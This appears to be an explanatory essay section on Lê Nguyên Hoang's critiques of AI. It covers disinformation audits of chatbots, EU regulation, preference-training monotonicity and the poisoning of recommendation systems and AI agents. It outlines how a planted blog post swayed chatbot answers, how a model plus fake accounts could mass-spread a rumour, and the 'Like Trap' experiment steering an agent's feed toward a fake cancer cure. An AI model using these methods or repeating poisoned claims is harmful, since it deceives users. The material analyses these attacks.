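Some of the early complaints are now out of date. In January 2023, ChatGPT had no information about events after 2021 and could handle about 3,500 words at a time. The revised paper warned that, because of this limit, a model might lose track of its developer's opening instructions in a long conversation. Current models can handle whole books, and chatbots can search the web. In slides for the French research institute INRAE, Thomas Schiex describes "thinking" models, which developers train further to work through a problem step by step. Hoang's description of a tool for people who care little about reliability is no longer fair to current chatbots, although they still make confident mistakes.

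Web search has also made chatbots easier to manipulate in one respect. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC journalist describes getting ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to say that the journalist was extremely good at eating hot dogs. The trick took 20 minutes, and the journalist writes that a single well-crafted blog post can be enough to change the tools' answers. The model reads the false claim when it answers a question instead of learning it in training, so this is not data poisoning in the strict sense. But it supports Hoang's broader point that anyone who can publish online can influence a system that relies on uncontrolled material.

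His warning about data collection still holds, and it now concerns many more people. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by April 2025, according to the University of Manchester's *The risks, threats and solutions*. The Hacker News reported that when OpenAI set out its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, it said that it never sells users' conversations to advertisers and that users can turn off personalised advertisements. These promises limit what OpenAI does with the data, but they don't address Hoang's complaint that the company would have the data in the first place.

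The criticism of release practices needs more qualification. European law has begun to require developers to publish a summary of their training material, which is more than OpenAI offered in 2023 but much less than an auditor would need to look for poisoned data. And in April 2026 Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so at least one leading company has held back a model on security grounds. However, Anthropic was worried about users misusing the model, whereas Hoang's paper is mainly about outsiders attacking models. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025), a survey of the chatbot's vulnerabilities, describes attacks on it as increasingly frequent.

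## Disinformation, accountability and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, Hoang returned to recommendation algorithms in *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The Dictatorship of Algorithms"), written with Fourquet. Hoang and Fourquet (2024) argue that these algorithms have controlled people's attention for a decade solely to profit from it. They blame the algorithms for isolation, compulsive use of social media, worse mental health, mass harassment, polarisation and calls to hatred. They see control of the algorithms by multinationals or authoritarian states as a danger to democracy and human rights, but think a democratic alternative is still possible.

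Some harms on this list follow more clearly from the diagnosis than others. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will encourage compulsive viewing almost by definition. Whether it polarises a country also depends on many other things, including the country's existing politics.

Science4All's videos make a similar case. Waag, a Dutch research institute, summarises it in *Science4All*, a short guide to the channel: platforms choose to optimise for engagement instead of truth or well-being, and this choice does predictable harm. Hoang also co-wrote a 2024 paper on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, someone who watches a video to the end has usually liked it, but an algorithm that searches millions of videos for the longest watch time will also find those that people can't stop watching and later regret. Waag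 promises that viewers will be able to explain radicalisation to a worried parent "with mathematical precision". That is too much to expect, because mathematics can show what a system is built to maximise, but finding out how many people it radicalises requires data about them.

### How disinformation could spread at scale

Generative AI makes it easy to produce material for these algorithms to spread. For example, someone who wants people to believe that a town's tap water causes infertility can have a language model write the rumour in five thousand ways, as a nurse, a worried father or a local reporter. Fake accounts then post the versions and like each other's posts. A recommendation algorithm treats the likes as a sign of interest and shows the posts to real residents, and the reactions of some residents spread the posts further. Finally, AI developers collect the pages as training text,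 and a later chatbot may repeat the rumour to someone who never saw the posts.

Weil and Curien describe much the same process in *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l'ère numérique*, a June 2026 report for the French Academy of Technologies. They warn that generative AI can manipulate the web's apparent consensus as one model's output floods the training data of others.

Romania provides the best example of the middle steps. Weil and Curien recount how Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian far-right presidential candidate, polled at about 1% in early November 2024 and won 22.94% in the first round on 24 November. He had not campaigned in person, had no activist organisation and declared no budget, but he was highly visible on TikTok. Declassified Romanian intelligence documents describe a coordinated campaign that used tens of thousands of accounts and networks of influencers.

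This is good evidence that organised accounts can win a candidate a great deal of attention. It is weaker evidence that they can win votes, since nobody knows how many of Georgescu's voters TikTok persuaded and how many wanted a protest candidate anyway. The campaign also did not depend on generative AI, since fake accounts and paid influencers could have done the same with human-written posts.

The best-known case of the last step is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted at least 193 sites. They mostly republish material from Russian news agencies and pro-Russian social media accounts. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of its English-language sites had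 only about a thousand visitors a month, so the network may well be aimed at search engines and AI systems rather than human readers.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways, and about a third of the 450 answers repeated the falsehood. An ordinary user would probably get false answers less often, because NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and one of the three prompts imitated someone who wanted to spread the claim.

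*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found much lower figures. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references came mostly in answers to questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and found little sign of successful manipulation.

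The two audits differ less than their headline figures suggest. A propagandist who invents a story will be almost the only source on it for a while, so the gap and the manipulation can occur together. But the audits do not show that the network changed what models learn in training. In NewsGuard's test, 56 answers linked to Pravda articles, which suggests that those chatbots had found the articles by searching the web. This is easier to fix than a problem in training, because a developer can block a known site from search results without retraining the model, although the network can then open new sites.

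### The case that the fear is overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, doubt that making false stories cheaper to produce changes much. Such stories were already cheap and plentiful before ChatGPT, they argue, and most people see few of them. The small minority who see many tend to look for them, often because they already distrust institutions. Producing more will have little effect if nobody wants to read them or no platform distributes them.

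They give similar answers to the fears that AI will make false content more convincing or tailor it to each reader. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes, but a real photograph with a false caption is often enough. Tailored messages still have to reach their targets, and there was only weak evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive.

Mercier, a cognitive scientist, also helped to edit a French policy brief, *Lutter contre la désinformation* (Darcy, 2025). It criticises governments for mostly reacting to disinformation, through fact-checking, debunking and crisis communication. One can therefore doubt that AI has transformed disinformation and still think that governments handle it badly.

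Weil and Curien concede to sceptics that some experiments suggest a single false story has only a limited effect on what people believe, and even less on what they do. They cautiously argue that the accumulation of such stories still increases distrust and divides society, and they call for a science of "infodemiology" to measure this effect.

The sceptics' argument is strongest against the first step of the mechanism, because making text cheaper to produce gains a propagandist little if readers' attention is the scarce resource. The argument is weaker against fake accounts, which are meant to spread material further than it would have spread on its own. The organisers in Romania seem to have used them this way on a large scale.

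Chatbots also weaken the point about demand. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a news story is true wants a correct answer, so a false answer can reach people who would never visit a propaganda site. Results from Alyukov and colleagues suggest this happens mainly on obscure questions, which limits how many people it affects. But both audits tested chatbots from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

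### Hoang's demands and European law

Hoang wants developers to answer for the harm their systems do, and wants independent audits before release. He also wants people to be able to trace who influences a model, and citizens to have a say in what influential algorithms promote. The EU's AI Act partly meets some of these demands. It covers "general-purpose" models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, developers' duties for new models apply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

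The Act requires much less auditing than Hoang asks for. Developers must write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. Developers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test their models (including by simulating attacks), reduce any large-scale risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. But they do not need a certificate before they start selling. The presumption of non-compliance that Hoang and his colleagues proposed in 2023 would require one. For recommendation algorithms, European law comes closer to Hoang's position, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

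Traceability is a harder problem. In its template for the public summary of training data, the Commission asks large developers to name the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content. Such a list might show that a developer used a particular forum, but not which users wrote the text or whether a thousand of them were the same person.

A complete list of contributors wouldn't protect a model by itself. In 2024 Hoang showed that a single poisoned example can take complete control of an undefended linear or logistic regression, however few parameters it has. Training settles where the pushes from all the examples cancel out. If attackers can put numbers of any size into one example, they can make it cancel all the others at whatever parameter values they choose. Restricting the size of the inputs can prevent this, so a developer needs to limit each contributor's influence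 as well as record it. The AI Act mentions data poisoning by name in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not in its rules for general-purpose models.

In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on liability for AI, but a revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that its product was defective. This resembles the presumption of non-compliance, but it applies only after someone has been harmed. The directive also does not cover harm spread thinly across society, such as a distorted election campaign.

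Weil and Curien would go further and have the law impose editorial responsibility for some recommendation algorithms. They argue that such algorithms make editorial choices in practice, although platforms describe themselves as technical intermediaries. They also want platforms to remove fake accounts more effectively and the largest ones to show an "artificiality score" on viral posts. They consider the existing European rules sound, but think regulators have too few resources, apply the rules too cautiously and impose penalties that do not deter. They warn that excessive regulation could threaten free expression and let disinformers pose as victims.

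Of these measures, removing fake accounts fits the evidence best. It would have helped in Romania whether people or machines wrote the posts, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. An artificiality score is less promising. Many honest people write with AI, and if the score measured only whether a machine had written a post, a false post by a person would get a reassuring score.

### Democratic control

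None of these laws lets citizens decide what an algorithm should promote. Alombert (2024) comes closer to this in *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a note for France's National Digital Council. She argues that the state should limit the power of platforms before it tries to control what citizens do on them. She supports basing recommendation algorithms on citizens' judgements. She also supports the "unbundling" of social networks, which would let outside organisations provide services, such as recommendations, that only the platform now provides. She and Hoang also contributed to a collection of essays on AI that ArTeC (2025) published in December 2025 with Les presses du réel.

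Unbundling would remove one of the main obstacles for Tournesol, which is that YouTube has no obligation to use Tournesol's judgements. The social network Bluesky lets users choose feeds that outsiders have built, and Tournesol now offers some there. But Bluesky is much smaller than YouTube, and people have to choose the feed. Those who do may already be careful about what they read.

Democratic control also requires that a model change in the direction people voted for. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking them to pick the better one. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot et al., 2025), which Hoang co-wrote, investigates why this training can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose a model gives answer A 30% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and someone prefers A. Training might reduce A to 25% and B to 5%. A is now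 five times as likely as B, up from one and a half times, so the model has improved by the measure used in training. But it gives A less often, and answers that nobody judged have risen from 50% to 70%.

Bareilles and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, these methods still respond correctly to small changes when the two compared answers are considered only relative to each other. They also identify conditions under which stronger guarantees hold. Their result is as much a problem for Hoang's own programme as for the companies, because even a secure and representative collection of judgements would not be enough if training could work against the people who supplied them.

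### Which AI to worry about first

Some people would accept most of this and still give it a low priority. They argue that if AI that outperforms people at nearly everything is coming, the most valuable work is making that AI safe, and improving video recommendations can wait.

Hoang and those who share his view reply, as he did in 2020, that everything else depends on good information. If recommendation algorithms bury warnings about AI under celebrity news, politicians are more likely to make bad decisions about it. In August 2021, for example, a major report from the UN's climate panel had to compete for attention with the footballer Lionel Messi's move to Paris Saint-Germain the same week. Polarisation and international tension could also make countries more likely to race each other to build powerful AI.

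The reply is plausible, but how convincing it is depends on how soon AGI arrives. Changing the business model of the largest platforms, or building a rival to them, would probably take many years. Someone who expects AGI in fifteen years could reasonably start there, but someone who expects it in three would do better to brief politicians directly. It is unclear how anyone would get the platforms to change, and Tournesol has struggled to grow. Supporters answer that people once said the same about regulating advanced AI, which has proved more feasible than they expected. They also think it would be useful to help the understaffed teams that enforce the Digital Services Act.

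The two priorities overlap in work on AI agents, programs that use a language model to act for their users, such as by sending emails or buying tickets. Unlike a poisoned chatbot, which may give someone bad advice, a poisoned agent can act on that advice before the person has read it. Such an attack could do more damage as agents become more capable and independent, so people worried about future AI also have reason to study it.

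### Agents and the work at Télécom Paris

According to Télécom Paris, where Hoang now works, his research interests include how far malicious actors can poison both recommendation algorithms and AI agents. He is also working on ways for people to build learning systems together while protecting sensitive data, resisting misuse and tracking who influenced the result. He teaches students about data poisoning, privacy leaks and attacks that fool a finished model with altered inputs. He sits on the AI ethics committee of the telecoms company Orange, and his co-written books include *Demain l'IA aux commandes* ("Tomorrow, AI in Command").

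*The Like Trap* (2026), an experiment by other researchers, shows how the two kinds of poisoning can combine. It examines AI agents on platforms that recommend posts similar to those a user has already liked. An attacker who wants to promote a fake cancer cure to an agent that follows gardening posts could begin with a post about growing herbs. If the agent likes it, the platform becomes more likely to show it a post about herbal teas, then one about herbal medicine, and finally the fake cure. The platform would probably not have recommended the last post at the start, because it has little to do with gardening.

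The researchers tested the attack in a simulated social network with 50 users, running 400 rounds for each. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, wrote the poisoned posts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for building AI agents, and used a DeepSeek language model. It could like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing. Poisoned posts came to make up a large share of that feed.

The agent's own likes changed the recommendations, so the attacker did not need to break into the platform or alter the agent's language model. But the researchers restarted the agent's session in every round, so it had no record of earlier posts and could not detect that its feed was gradually changing. An agent with a memory might detect the change, or it might treat the earlier posts as evidence of what its user wants.
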